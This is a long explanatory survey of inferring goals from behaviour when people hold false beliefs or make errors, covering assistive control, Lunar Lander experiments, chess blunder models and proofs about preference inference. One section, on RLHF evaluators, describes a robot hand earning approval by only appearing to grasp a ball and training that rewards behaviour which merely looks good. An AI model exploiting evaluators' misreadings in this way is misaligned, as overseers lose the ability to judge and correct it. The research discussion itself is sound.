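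Reddy and colleagues avoid the problem by first watching the person do tasks with known goals. Suppose an experimenter asks the person to reach the left target, and the person presses the left button. The probability that the person thinks the buttons are normal rises from 50% to 95%. If the person later presses the left button when the observer does not know their goal, the observer can be 91% sure that they want the left target. After two tasks with known goals, this figure rises to 95%, almost as high as if the observer had already known the person's belief.

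### From actions to beliefs

A program can learn a device's dynamics from records of what happened after each action. But the outcome that a mistaken person expected never happened, so it isn't in the records, and the program has to infer it from the action the person chose.

Reddy and colleagues assume that people choose according to a version of the Boltzmann formula:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Here, s is the current situation, a is an action, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the person expects if they take that action and then carry on towards the goal. The formula has no β because changing the scale of the rewards has the same effect.

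The expected totals have to be consistent with what the person believes. Someone who expects a button to take them to the target should value pressing it, and someone who expects it to take them over a cliff should not. The method expresses this as a condition on Q:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum covers every situation s′ that might come next. T is the internal model, which gives the probability the person assigns to each of these situations, and R is the reward for reaching s′. V(s′) is the value of being in s′ to someone who will keep choosing in the same noisy way. It equals the logarithm of Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)) over the actions a′ available in s′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

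The program then looks for a single internal model, shared by all the tasks, along with a separate set of Q values for each task. It tries to make the person's actions as probable as possible without breaking the condition, by minimising

−Σ log P(observed action) + (ρ/2) × Σ δ²

where δ is the difference between the two sides of the condition, and ρ sets the penalty for such differences. If there are too many situations to check them all, the program checks a random sample.

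For example, suppose one press of the two-button device ends the task and reaching the target is worth 3. Let p be the probability the person assigns to each button moving the device in the direction on its label. When the target is on the left, pressing left is worth 3p to them and pressing right is worth 3(1 − p). If they press left in nine out of ten attempts, the best-fitting p is about 0.87. If they press left in only one out of ten, it is about 0.13, so they probably know that the buttons are reversed.

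Even when the goals are known, several internal models may explain a person's actions equally well. With data from only one task, the program can explain every action by assuming that the person expected that action to lead straight to the target. Data from several tasks helps because the same button, pressed in the same place, cannot lead straight to every target.

Reddy and colleagues also tried adding the assumption that the person expects each control to do what one of the controls really does. This suits someone who has mixed up the buttons, but not someone who ignores inertia, because no control produces the movement they expect.

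The method also assumes that the person plans almost perfectly given what they believe, and that their beliefs don't change during the observations. Reddy and colleagues think fixed beliefs are reasonable for people who have practised with a system but still find it hard to control. The program must also be given the real dynamics, or learn them separately. In principle it could work without being given the goals, but the researchers found that the correct internal model was then usually too difficult to learn.

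### Correcting controls and correcting IRL

An assistant can use the internal model to correct a person's control input. When the person presses a button, the assistant works out what they expect to happen next, then takes whichever action will really have the most similar effect. Formally, it chooses the action a that minimises

D_KL( T_internal(s′ | s, button pressed) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With the reversed buttons, the person presses left because they expect to move left, and the assistant sends the signal for the right button, which really does move the device left. The assistant does not have to know which target the person is heading for, only what they want to happen next.

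The internal model can also improve IRL. Standard methods assume that people know what their actions do, so these methods would infer from someone's presses of the reversed buttons that the person wanted the target on the right. Reddy and colleagues took a standard IRL method, replaced this assumption with the learned internal model, and changed nothing else.

They tested both uses on simulated people whose beliefs they had chosen. In one test, a simulated person who had mixed up the four direction controls tried to reach a target, which could be any square on a 49-square grid. The program learned from 1,000 attempts at each training task. It learned the person's internal model more accurately with more tasks, and when the controls were mixed up in the same way everywhere rather than differently from place to place.

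In another test, the arrow keys controlled acceleration, but the simulated person believed that the keys controlled velocity and that there was no inertia. Without assistance, this person swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The program correctly learned both beliefs, and with its help the person tended to go straight to the target.

The researchers tested IRL on the grid with the controls mixed up in the same way everywhere. Standard IRL failed to learn what the person wanted, but IRL with the learned internal model recovered the rewards accurately. They also tried estimating the rewards and the internal model together, without first using data from tasks with known goals. This did better than chance but much worse than learning the internal model first.

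As in the main tests of SIPS, the simulated people made only the kind of mistake that the program assumed, so these results cannot show how often false beliefs cause real people's errors.

### Landing a simulated spacecraft

To find out whether the method could help real people, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 participants to play Lunar Lander. In this game, the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites provided nine tasks with known goals. After a short practice, each participant played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance. The researchers varied which came first, so that practice would not favour either condition.

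Without assistance, people often crashed and seemed to underestimate gravity. To estimate what physics they expected, the researchers generated 100 versions of the game with random values for seven settings, such as engine power, and compared how well each version explained the players' actions. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings. People played as though the game were slower than it was, with weaker forces and more time to react. The assistant therefore replaced each input with the one whose real effect was closest to the effect the player's input would have had in the slower game.

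Participants landed successfully more often and crashed less often with assistance (p < 0.0001 for both). Reddy and colleagues graph the rates without listing them, but their test statistics, F(1, 11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, imply that the average improvement was about three times its standard deviation across participants, so nearly everyone probably benefited. The spacecraft also flew 30% more slowly, and participants made 84 control inputs per minute instead of 18, which helped them keep it stable.

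Participants also rated how much they agreed with ten statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for six of them.

| Statement | Alone | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
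| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The difference for "My actions were carried out" was not statistically reliable, but the others were. Players evidently felt that the assisted game did what they meant. They still found it hard, since on average they disagreed that they had avoided crashing.

The results are strong evidence that the assistance helps, but weaker evidence that players had a false belief about the speed of the game. A player who understood the physics but reacted slowly might play as though the game were slower, and would also do better with a slower spacecraft. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because planning with the full one takes too much computation. The study compared this assistance only with no assistance, so another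 way of slowing the spacecraft might have worked equally well. Asking players to predict where a spacecraft would drift with its engines off would help distinguish a false belief from slow reactions.

The study also did not tailor the assistance to each player. Some participants played the assisted rounds first, before the researchers had seen them play alone, so the researchers trained each participant's assistant on the unassisted play of all earlier participants. They compared the resulting model with one trained only on the participant's own unassisted rounds, and report that the two were the same. The players may all have made the same mistake, or the method may have been too coarse to detect differences between them.

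### Inferring the goal and the internal model together

Neuroscientists often cannot tell an animal which goal to pursue, and they cannot ask what it believes. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) describes two common ways to analyze its behavior: inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards but assumes that the observer knows the dynamics, and inverse optimal control, which infers the animal's beliefs about the dynamics but assumes that the observer knows the rewards. Inverse rational control infers both. It treats the animal as acting optimally on assumptions that may be wrong, which *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) calls being "rational but not optimal".

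Kwon and colleagues tested their version of the method on a task in which an agent steers through a virtual landscape to a firefly that lights up briefly and then disappears. The texture of the ground shows the agent roughly how fast it is moving but provides no landmarks, so the agent has to keep track of its position and stop where it thinks the firefly was. It might stop in the wrong place because it misjudges the effect of its controls or the reliability of its senses.

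The researchers first train one neural network to choose actions that make sense given any combination of rewards and assumptions in a chosen family. They then search for the combination that makes the observed movements most probable. An observer cannot know exactly what the agent saw, so the calculation averages over many simulated versions of its observations. From 500 recorded attempts by a simulated agent, the method accurately recovered the agent's rewards and assumptions.

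The method avoids the ambiguity in the reversed-buttons example by limiting the explanations it considers. The researchers specified the form of the task and of the rewards, so they only had to estimate a set of numbers, and the simulated agent belonged to the same family as the agents they searched. If they had also considered agents that wanted to avoid fireflies and misunderstood their controls, the same movements might have had two explanations.

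Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, also estimated an agent's rewards and internal model together, then looked in neural activity for signs of the beliefs they had inferred. According to Pitkow, who worked on both papers, they demonstrated this on an artificial neural network they had trained to forage.

*Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) provides more direct evidence from rhesus monkeys using a brain-machine interface, which converts recorded brain activity into movement. Experimenters design the conversion, so they know the real dynamics exactly. Golub and colleagues found that the mismatch between the monkeys' internal models and the real interface explained roughly 65% of the movement errors. Wrong internal models can therefore cause a large share of real mistakes, although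 a brain-machine interface is much less familiar than most tools people use.

Economists have studied similar problems under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a standard model in that field yields the same choice formula that Reddy and colleagues use. Economists also face the problem that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe an IRL system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, the largest published application they know of. If some of those travellers took a slower road because they did not know about a faster one, a method that ignores false beliefs could infer the wrong preferences, as in the closed noodle shop example.

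With enough suitable data, a program may not need an explicit model of people's mistakes. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a program on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards to learn which rewards tend to produce which behaviour. The examples can include bad planning, clumsy execution and actions meant to communicate a goal instead of achieving it. The method scored close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour, but it relies on people behaving like those in the training examples. A program trained only on people who had not noticed the reversed buttons would learn that pressing left means wanting to go left, and would misread anyone who had noticed.

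### Evaluators who misread what an AI system did

People can also be wrong about what they have just watched. This matters because developers often train AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people judge a system's behaviour and the system learns to produce behaviour they approve of. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

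Lang and Forré propose crediting feedback to what the evaluator believes the system did. If the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, their approval shows that they want it to grasp the ball. Formally, they describe behaviour as a set of features, each of which is worth something to the evaluator:

score = Σ (how far the evaluator believes the feature is present × its worth)

true value = Σ (how far the feature is really present × its worth)

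Given what the evaluator believed, a program can work out from the scores what each feature is worth, then apply those values to what the system really did.

One of their examples is about code with security vulnerabilities. In the simplified version below, which uses invented numbers, the evaluator thinks valid code is worth 1 and a vulnerability is worth −3.

| Code | What it contains | What the evaluator believes it contains | Score |
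|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid code | Valid code | 1 |
| B | Valid code with a vulnerability | Valid code | 1 |
| C | Valid code with a vulnerability | Valid code with a vulnerability | −2 |

Suppose a program is given only the scores for A and B. If it does not model the evaluator's beliefs, it will infer that vulnerabilities do not matter, because B scores as well as A. If it accounts for the evaluator having missed the vulnerability in B, it will infer nothing about vulnerabilities from these scores. However, it could still end up with a reward function that favours them, since neither score rules this out.

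Adding C solves the problem for the program that is given the evaluator's beliefs. It can attribute the drop from 1 to −2 to the vulnerability, and B doesn't distort its estimate. The program that ignores beliefs has two different scores for what it treats as the same kind of code. Its best-fitting value for the vulnerability is −1.5, half the evaluator's actual value of −3.

For this to work, evaluators must notice each kind of problem that can occur at least some of the time. The program must also know what they believed, though Lang and Forré prove that it can use a different model of those beliefs if that model can represent every combination of values and scores that the true one can, and if the scores determine the values.

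They suggest building such a model from large AI models, with one representing what really happened and another imitating the evaluator's understanding. The imitator might be an earlier, less capable version of the same model, or the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this imitation the most speculative part of the proposal, and they have not tested it in experiments.

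The physics in Lunar Lander stayed the same whatever the players believed, but an AI system in training changes in response to its evaluators' mistakes, because behaviour that looks good earns approval even when it is bad. A model of the evaluators' beliefs that was accurate at the start of training could therefore miss misunderstandings that arise later.

### When the person was right

When Reddy and colleagues' assistant correctly identifies a person's internal model as accurate, it does not interfere, because the control the person chooses already does what they expect. The danger is that the assistant may wrongly conclude that the person is mistaken.

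Suppose 80% of the people who use the device with reversed buttons think the buttons are normal and 20% know about the fault. An assistant that swaps the buttons for everyone will send the informed 20% the wrong way. Asking each person to reach one named target would prevent most of these mistakes. If the assistant asks someone to go left and they press the right-hand button, the probability that they think the buttons are normal falls from 80% to 17% with β = 3, so the assistant should leave their controls alone. The Lunar Lander assistant carried a similar risk because it learned from earlier players. An expert who had already adjusted to the speed of the game would have received help meant for people who had not.

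People also correct their own mistakes. Someone who presses left and sees the device move right will probably work out what is wrong after a few tries. If the assistant keeps swapping the buttons after that, it causes the error it was supposed to prevent. If it swaps them from the beginning, the person never finds out about the fault and will be unprepared if the assistant stops working. They may not even realise they are getting help, since when the assistant was replacing their actions, Lunar Lander players were no less inclined to say that those actions were carried out.

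The assistant may also be wrong about the world. Suppose a driver has seen ice on the road and starts braking early, but the car's software assumes the road is dry. The software may infer that the driver thinks the brakes are weak. It will then brake more lightly to produce the small effect the driver seems to expect, and the car will hardly slow down.

The choice formula does not prevent this mistake. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume choices look random because the person knows something the researcher does not. Reddy and colleagues use the same formula but attribute systematic errors to the person's false beliefs. When a person and a program disagree, the formula alone cannot show which is wrong.

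Lang and Forré's proposal has a similar weakness. An evaluator might give code a low score because they have found a vulnerability that is missing from the program's model of the code. The program could infer that the evaluator imagined the vulnerability. It would learn that the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, but would still treat that code as safe.

When there is time, an assistant can avoid some of these problems by telling the person about the apparent mistake instead of silently correcting it. A message that the buttons are reversed helps someone who did not know and barely inconveniences someone who did. It also gives the person a chance to object if the assistant is wrong. But this would be difficult in Lunar Lander, where assisted players made more than one control input per second.

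## Chess records as a test of error models

A computer can often tell whether a chess player has made a mistake, whereas a car's software may be unable to tell whether a driver is wrong about ice on the road. *Engines*, the programs that play chess, are now much stronger than any person and can identify most serious mistakes. For positions with only a few pieces left, *endgame tablebases* list the result of perfect play, so they show with certainty which moves gave up a win or a draw.

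Websites have recorded hundreds of millions of chess games, often with the players' ratings and the time on their clocks. Since the players nearly always want to win, researchers can test an error model against real mistakes without first guessing the goal.

Chess records are an excellent source of data on how often players who want to win make a losing move. They barely test goal inference itself, because hardly anyone wants to lose, so the records contain almost nothing about players with that goal.

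### What predicts a blunder

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases for positions with at most six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result the player could force, for example by turning a win into a draw. After excluding positions that were already lost, they had 24.6 million decisions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 from international tournaments.

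They compared the difficulty of the position with the player's skill and the time left. Chess ratings measure skill, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent averages about 0.91 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. They mainly measured difficulty by *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen move is a blunder.

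The researchers then trained a program to predict whether an amateur had blundered. Half of the examples were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also repeated the test within each of 25 common positions, where difficulty could not vary.

| What the program knew | Across many positions | Within one position |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% | not applicable |
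| Ratings | 55% | 62% |
| Time left | 53% | 54% |
| All of these | 75% | 63% |

Predictions based on blunder potential alone were right 73% of the time. In an online quiz, 720 people from chess forums saw pairs of positions and judged which one had led to a blunder. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program.

Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised errors more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. A player rated 1800 still almost always beats one rated 1200, but a small advantage on each move is enough to produce that result over a whole game.

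Amateurs with three minutes for the whole game blundered much more often when they had less than ten seconds left, but extra time beyond that made little difference. They also blundered more on moves they had thought about longer, even in the same position, presumably because people think longest when they are unsure.

Anderson and colleagues found that a simple rule roughly described how blunders increased with difficulty. It assumes that a player is *c* times as likely to choose any particular safe move as any particular blunder:

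P(blunder) = x / (x + c(1 − x))

Here x is the blunder potential. The best-fitting c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. The formula is the same as Boltzmann noise if every safe move is worth 1 and every blunder 0, with β equal to the natural logarithm of c, or about 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the tournament players.

The rule shows why an observer should consider the position before drawing conclusions from a blunder. Suppose an observer is 99% sure that an amateur wants to win, and assumes that someone who wanted to lose would favour blunders by the same factor of 15 by which someone who wants to win favours other moves. If 18 of the 20 legal moves are blunders, an amateur who wants to win will blunder 37.5% of the time, so seeing a blunder lowers the observer's confidence only to 97%. If just two are blunders, such an amateur will blunder only 0.7% of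 the time, and seeing one lowers that confidence to 54%. The factor of 15 for players who want to win comes from millions of real decisions, but the matching figure for players who want to lose is a guess.

Random noise fits the data less well when the researchers look at individual positions. In a Boltzmann model, a player with a higher β blunders less often in every position. But in several of the most common positions, players of all ratings blundered about equally often, and in several others, stronger players blundered more. These blunders do not seem deliberate. In the examples the researchers describe, the player could force a win and could not do worse than draw, so there was nothing to gain by giving up the win. Experienced players may have learnt a habit that fails in these positions.

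How hard a mistake is to punish also affects how often people make it. When only one move was safe, players blundered more if their opponent could easily go wrong in reply. One would expect this if players judge a move by imagining the reply. When only one move was a blunder, players blundered less if their opponent could easily go wrong, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Professionals and an engine of similar strength

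A bounded planner should make mistakes because it stops searching too soon. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, tested how well this describes professional chess players. They collected more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 tournament games between players rated at least 2,500. They also limited an engine's search until it played at roughly the professionals' level, and recorded the move it chose in each position. They then used a much stronger version of the engine to evaluate both the player's move and the limited engine's move.

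The professional's move was as good as the limited engine's about 60% of the time. To study what made it better or worse in the remaining cases, the researchers compared each player's moves only with that player's other moves in the same game.

| Circumstance | Change in chance of playing better than the engine | Change in chance of playing worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by more than half a pawn | no reliable change | +7.9 points |
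| Behind by more than half a pawn | +3.1 points | −2.5 points |
| One more hour on the clock | +3.9 points | −2.5 points |
| Twenty moves later in the game | −3.6 points | no reliable change |

In complex positions, professionals were more likely both to outplay the engine and to play worse than it. The limited engine always searches to the same depth, regardless of the clock or the player's fatigue, so a fixed search budget cannot explain these patterns.

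Professionals also departed from the engine's standard more often when they moved quickly, but their quick moves were better on average. Strittmatter and colleagues take this as a sign of intuition and experience. Players probably move fastest in positions they recognise, so the result does not mean that hurrying helps.

Some apparent mistakes by players who were ahead may not have been mistakes. The researchers suggest that these players may have preferred safer moves or simpler positions. An engine measures an advantage in pawns, but a player two pawns ahead may sensibly give back half a pawn to reach a position that is easy to win. In chess, too, calling a move an error assumes something about what the player values. Tablebases largely avoid this problem because they classify positions only as won, drawn or lost. Even so, two moves that keep a draw may differ in how likely a human opponent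 is to go wrong afterwards.

### Estimating how far a player searched

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the range of search budgets for their simulated planners in advance. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas estimate the budget from behaviour instead. They treat it as a *latent*, or hidden, variable that determines how long a person's reasoning runs before they act:

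P(a | s) = Σ P(b | η) × P(a | s, R, b)

The sum runs over every possible budget b. P(a | s, R, b) is the probability that a planner with that budget and reward function R takes action a in situation s. η describes how often a person or group uses each budget. The method can estimate goals and limits on reasoning together by searching for the R and η that make all the observed actions most probable.

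Suppose a planner finds a chess move 10% of the time with a short search and 70% of the time with a long one. A group of players that finds it 40% of the time can then be modeled as half using the short search and half using the long one. A Boltzmann model could also produce 40% by adding noise, but it would then predict extra mistakes in positions where even a short search finds the best move. This is because Boltzmann noise depends on how much better one action is than another, regardless of how hard the better action is to find.

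Running a separate search for every budget would be slow. The researchers therefore use *anytime algorithms*, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. One search of 100 steps also provides the answers for every shorter search.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each with an unknown reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted their next moves correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and inferred almost perfectly how far ahead each agent looked. The Boltzmann model estimated much the same level of noise for all five agents. However, the agents planned exactly as the method assumed, and Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to wrong estimates of the rewards, so knowing how far an agent looked ahead was not enough to infer its rewards exactly.

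The second test used nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. The budget is the number of steps players take in reasoning about how the other will choose or understand words. With budgets fitted to groups of players at different skill levels, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version and 83.3% for taking the words literally. It did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version when the groups were based on the difficulty of the colours. The inferred budgets were still plausible, since the least successful pairs seemed to speak literally while more successful pairs sometimes anticipated misunderstandings.

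For chess, the researchers assumed that all players wanted to win and estimated only their search budgets. The search starts from a neural network's guess about what a person would play and explores the most promising lines. They compared this model with an existing method rather than a plain Boltzmann model. The existing method gives all players the same amount of search and estimates how much they rely on the network's first guess.

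| Model of the player | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| First guess only, without search | 42.1% |
| Same search for everyone | 43.6% |
| Reliance on the first guess, estimated by rating | 43.8% |
| Search budget, estimated by rating | 44.2% |

An improvement of 0.4 percentage points is small. The inferred budgets are stronger evidence for the method, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, although the method did not require this.

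These budgets may measure more than how long people search. The model evaluates the positions it reaches the same way for every player, so it cannot represent a strong player who evaluates a position better at a glance. Such a player would seem to have searched further. The professionals studied by Strittmatter and colleagues played good moves quickly, which suggests that this happens often.

### Programs trained on human moves

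Weakening a strong engine does not necessarily make it err like a person. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, limited the engine Stockfish to 15 different search depths and tested how well each version predicted amateurs' moves. Stronger versions predicted better for players at almost every level, including weak ones. Weak players also make many good moves, which a strong engine will predict. When they make mistakes, a shallow engine apparently tends to make different ones.

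This is consistent with the results on search budgets, because that search began with a guess learned from human games. It suggests that limited search has to start from the moves people would consider.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a program called Maia on games from the website Lichess to predict the moves people would play. Maia consists of nine neural networks, one for each 100-point range of ratings between 1100 and 1900, and does not search through future moves. Each network was most accurate for players rated close to those it was trained on. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict when a person was about to blunder, and it did much better than simpler methods.

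A successor, Maia-2 (2024), covers all skill levels with a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Allie can search longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. In a study of 7,483 online games, its playing strength with this search was on average within 49 rating points of its opponents'. But the search improved its predictions of human moves by only 0.2 percentage points, so playing at a person's level is much easier than making the same mistakes they do.

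*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared these programs on the same 884,049 positions from fast games. The table also includes GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model.

| Program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
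| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

*Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves, and *Amadeus* (2026), published in September, still cites its 57.1%.

These figures count all moves, good and bad, so they do not show how well the programs predict errors. The test positions also exclude moves by players with less than 30 seconds left, when blunders are especially common. No program could reach 100%, because players choose different moves in the same position. If 60% choose one move and 40% another, a program that names a single move can be right at most 60% of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly objects that this measure misses the natural variability of human decisions.

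Maia-3 predicts better when it also receives the previous seven positions. Under the rules of chess, earlier moves are almost irrelevant to finding the best move, but they can reveal a plan the player has already started. Monroe and colleagues mention plans as one reason to include the earlier positions, along with weaknesses the player has already shown.

Other programs predict the moves of individual players. According to *Matilda*, retraining Maia on one player's games improves its predictions by four to five percentage points but takes at least 5,000 games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a newer method that starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games. An observer who knows a player's habits can more easily recognise a recurring mistake, instead of treating each occurrence as new evidence about the goal.

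### Predicting an error and explaining it

A program may predict a beginner's blunder without reproducing the reasoning behind it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered when given a low rating but found the best move when given a high one. The aim was to find out whether the program has less chess knowledge when it imitates weaker players.

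Simple classifiers trained on the activity inside the network detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, with about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating. The activity still contained information about a threat even when the program played a move that ignored it.

The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It reached 80.0% even when the retraining used only the network's activity at the highest rating. Most of the information Maia-2 needed to find the best move was therefore present in its internal activity while it was playing like a beginner.

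Beginners may blunder for the same reason as the network, knowing what a threat is but failing to act on it. The 172 concepts describe only the current board, so the classifiers could not show whether the network was following a sequence of moves that a beginner would miss. Jiao and colleagues conclude only that imitating a novice's moves does not show that a program has the novice's knowledge.

The reason for an error matters to anyone who wants to help the player. One beginner might lose a queen because they didn't notice a bishop across the board, while another saw the bishop but miscounted the captures that would follow. A program could predict both moves equally well, but pointing out the bishop would help only the first player, while more time might help the second. Researchers could compare explanations by giving players a hint or extra time and checking which explanation predicts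 how their moves change.

Explanations also matter for inferring goals. Maia can estimate how likely a player of a given rating is to make a move, and it is probably a better error model than Boltzmann noise for players trying to win. But it has no separate reward function that an observer could reverse to predict how the same player would move if they wanted to lose. A planner with an estimated search budget does have one, but ordinary games can't show whether its predictions for a player trying to lose would be right.

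An experiment could supply the missing evidence by secretly asking some players to win, some to draw and some to lose without making it obvious. Observers would then try to infer each player's goal from the moves. Players told to lose would presumably try to disguise their bad moves as honest mistakes, so their goal would be harder to recognise than that of a parent letting a child win.

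## Proofs about what behaviour alone can reveal

Secretly telling some players to lose would give researchers evidence that ordinary games lack. An observer would have far more evidence with a complete list of the moves a player would make in every position, against any opponent and with any amount of time left. This observer could predict the player perfectly and would learn nothing from watching another game. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even this observer could not deduce what the player wants.

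They represent a person as a planner p and a reward function R, which together produce the person's policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner p includes the person's false beliefs as well as their reasoning. The observer knows the policy π and the rules of the environment, and tries to work out p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that always produces π, whatever the reward function is, suffices to prove this.

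Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Doubling every reward does not change any choices, so it hardly matters that an observer cannot detect it. Some disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. More environments will not necessarily remove this one, because there is always a planner that accounts for whatever the person does in each.

### Three explanations of one losing move

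The player who takes a rook and allows checkmate illustrates the theorem. The three explanations below all predict the same move in this position and every other.

| Explanation | What the player wants | How the player chooses | Taking the rook was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible player | To win | Looks one move ahead | A mistake |
| Perfect optimiser | To make exactly the moves she makes | Always picks the move she values most | What she wanted |
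| Contrary player | To lose | Picks whatever the fallible player would pick in order to win | A failed attempt to lose that worked by accident |

The perfect optimiser's reward function gives 1 to each move on the observer's list and 0 to every other move. It fits the player's behaviour perfectly but would be useless for teaching her chess, because it implies that she has nothing to learn.

To define the contrary player, Armstrong and Mindermann give every planner p a negative, −p, which does for any reward function what p would do for the opposite one. Reversing both the planner and the reward function therefore changes nothing:

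(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A further explanation is that the player wants nothing at all and makes her moves out of habit.

A machine that had to act on the player's behalf with only the list of moves would risk a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about machines that have no information about the true reward function. Whatever such a machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any behaviour could cause under any reward function. The list of moves rules out no reward function, so having it does not lower this bound.

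### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Most people would reject the contrary player as absurdly complicated. Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this principle does not work for inferring goals from behaviour alone.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

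1. *Any explanation contains the policy.* Given a planner and a reward function, a short instruction to run one on the other produces the policy. The policy therefore cannot be much more complex than the simplest explanation of it.
2. *The policy almost contains the bad explanations.* Given the policy, a short program can produce the perfect optimiser by rewarding each listed move, or the creature of habit by ignoring rewards.
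3. *The bad explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.* Only the few extra instructions separate them from the minimum.

The fallible player could still be equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a real person would be much more complex, because it has to identify which parts of the person's behaviour are errors and how large those errors are. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes these effects, but a sensible explanation must also specify what each person would have paid without them. People from different cultures make different judgements about this, and so does the same person on different occasions, which suggests that the policy does not determine the answer.

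If the conjecture is right, the difference in prior probability could be enormous. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program, so an explanation 100 bits longer than another starts at odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against. No further observation can change those odds, because both explanations make the same predictions.

The conjecture is less convincing for a chess program than for a person. The shortest description of a program's moves may well be its code, which contains a search and a way of scoring positions. Simplicity would then barely distinguish the sensible explanation from the bad ones.

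The argument about the contrary player doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the planner and the reward function takes only a short instruction, so neither version can be much simpler than the other. One could still be slightly simpler, and under the prior above, a difference of even ten bits would make it about a thousand times as likely. But the proof doesn't show that the simpler version would be the right one, and which version is simpler could depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann's results hold only for "reasonable" languages, because someone could design a language that gives the fallible player a one-letter name. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

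Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length still does not favour the sensible explanation. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, since each of the bad explanations makes one of them trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude the standard bad explanations, but it would allow a mixture in which the player acts from habit in some positions and optimises perfectly in others.

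Armstrong and Mindermann think the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which goals are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that the observer cannot deduce from behaviour alone. One might be that people seldom work reliably against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for the observer to learn the rest from data.

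### Better predictions do not identify mistakes

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a related but informal argument. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks how to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the *easy* goal inference problem, because a real machine would have much less to work with, and considers it wide open.

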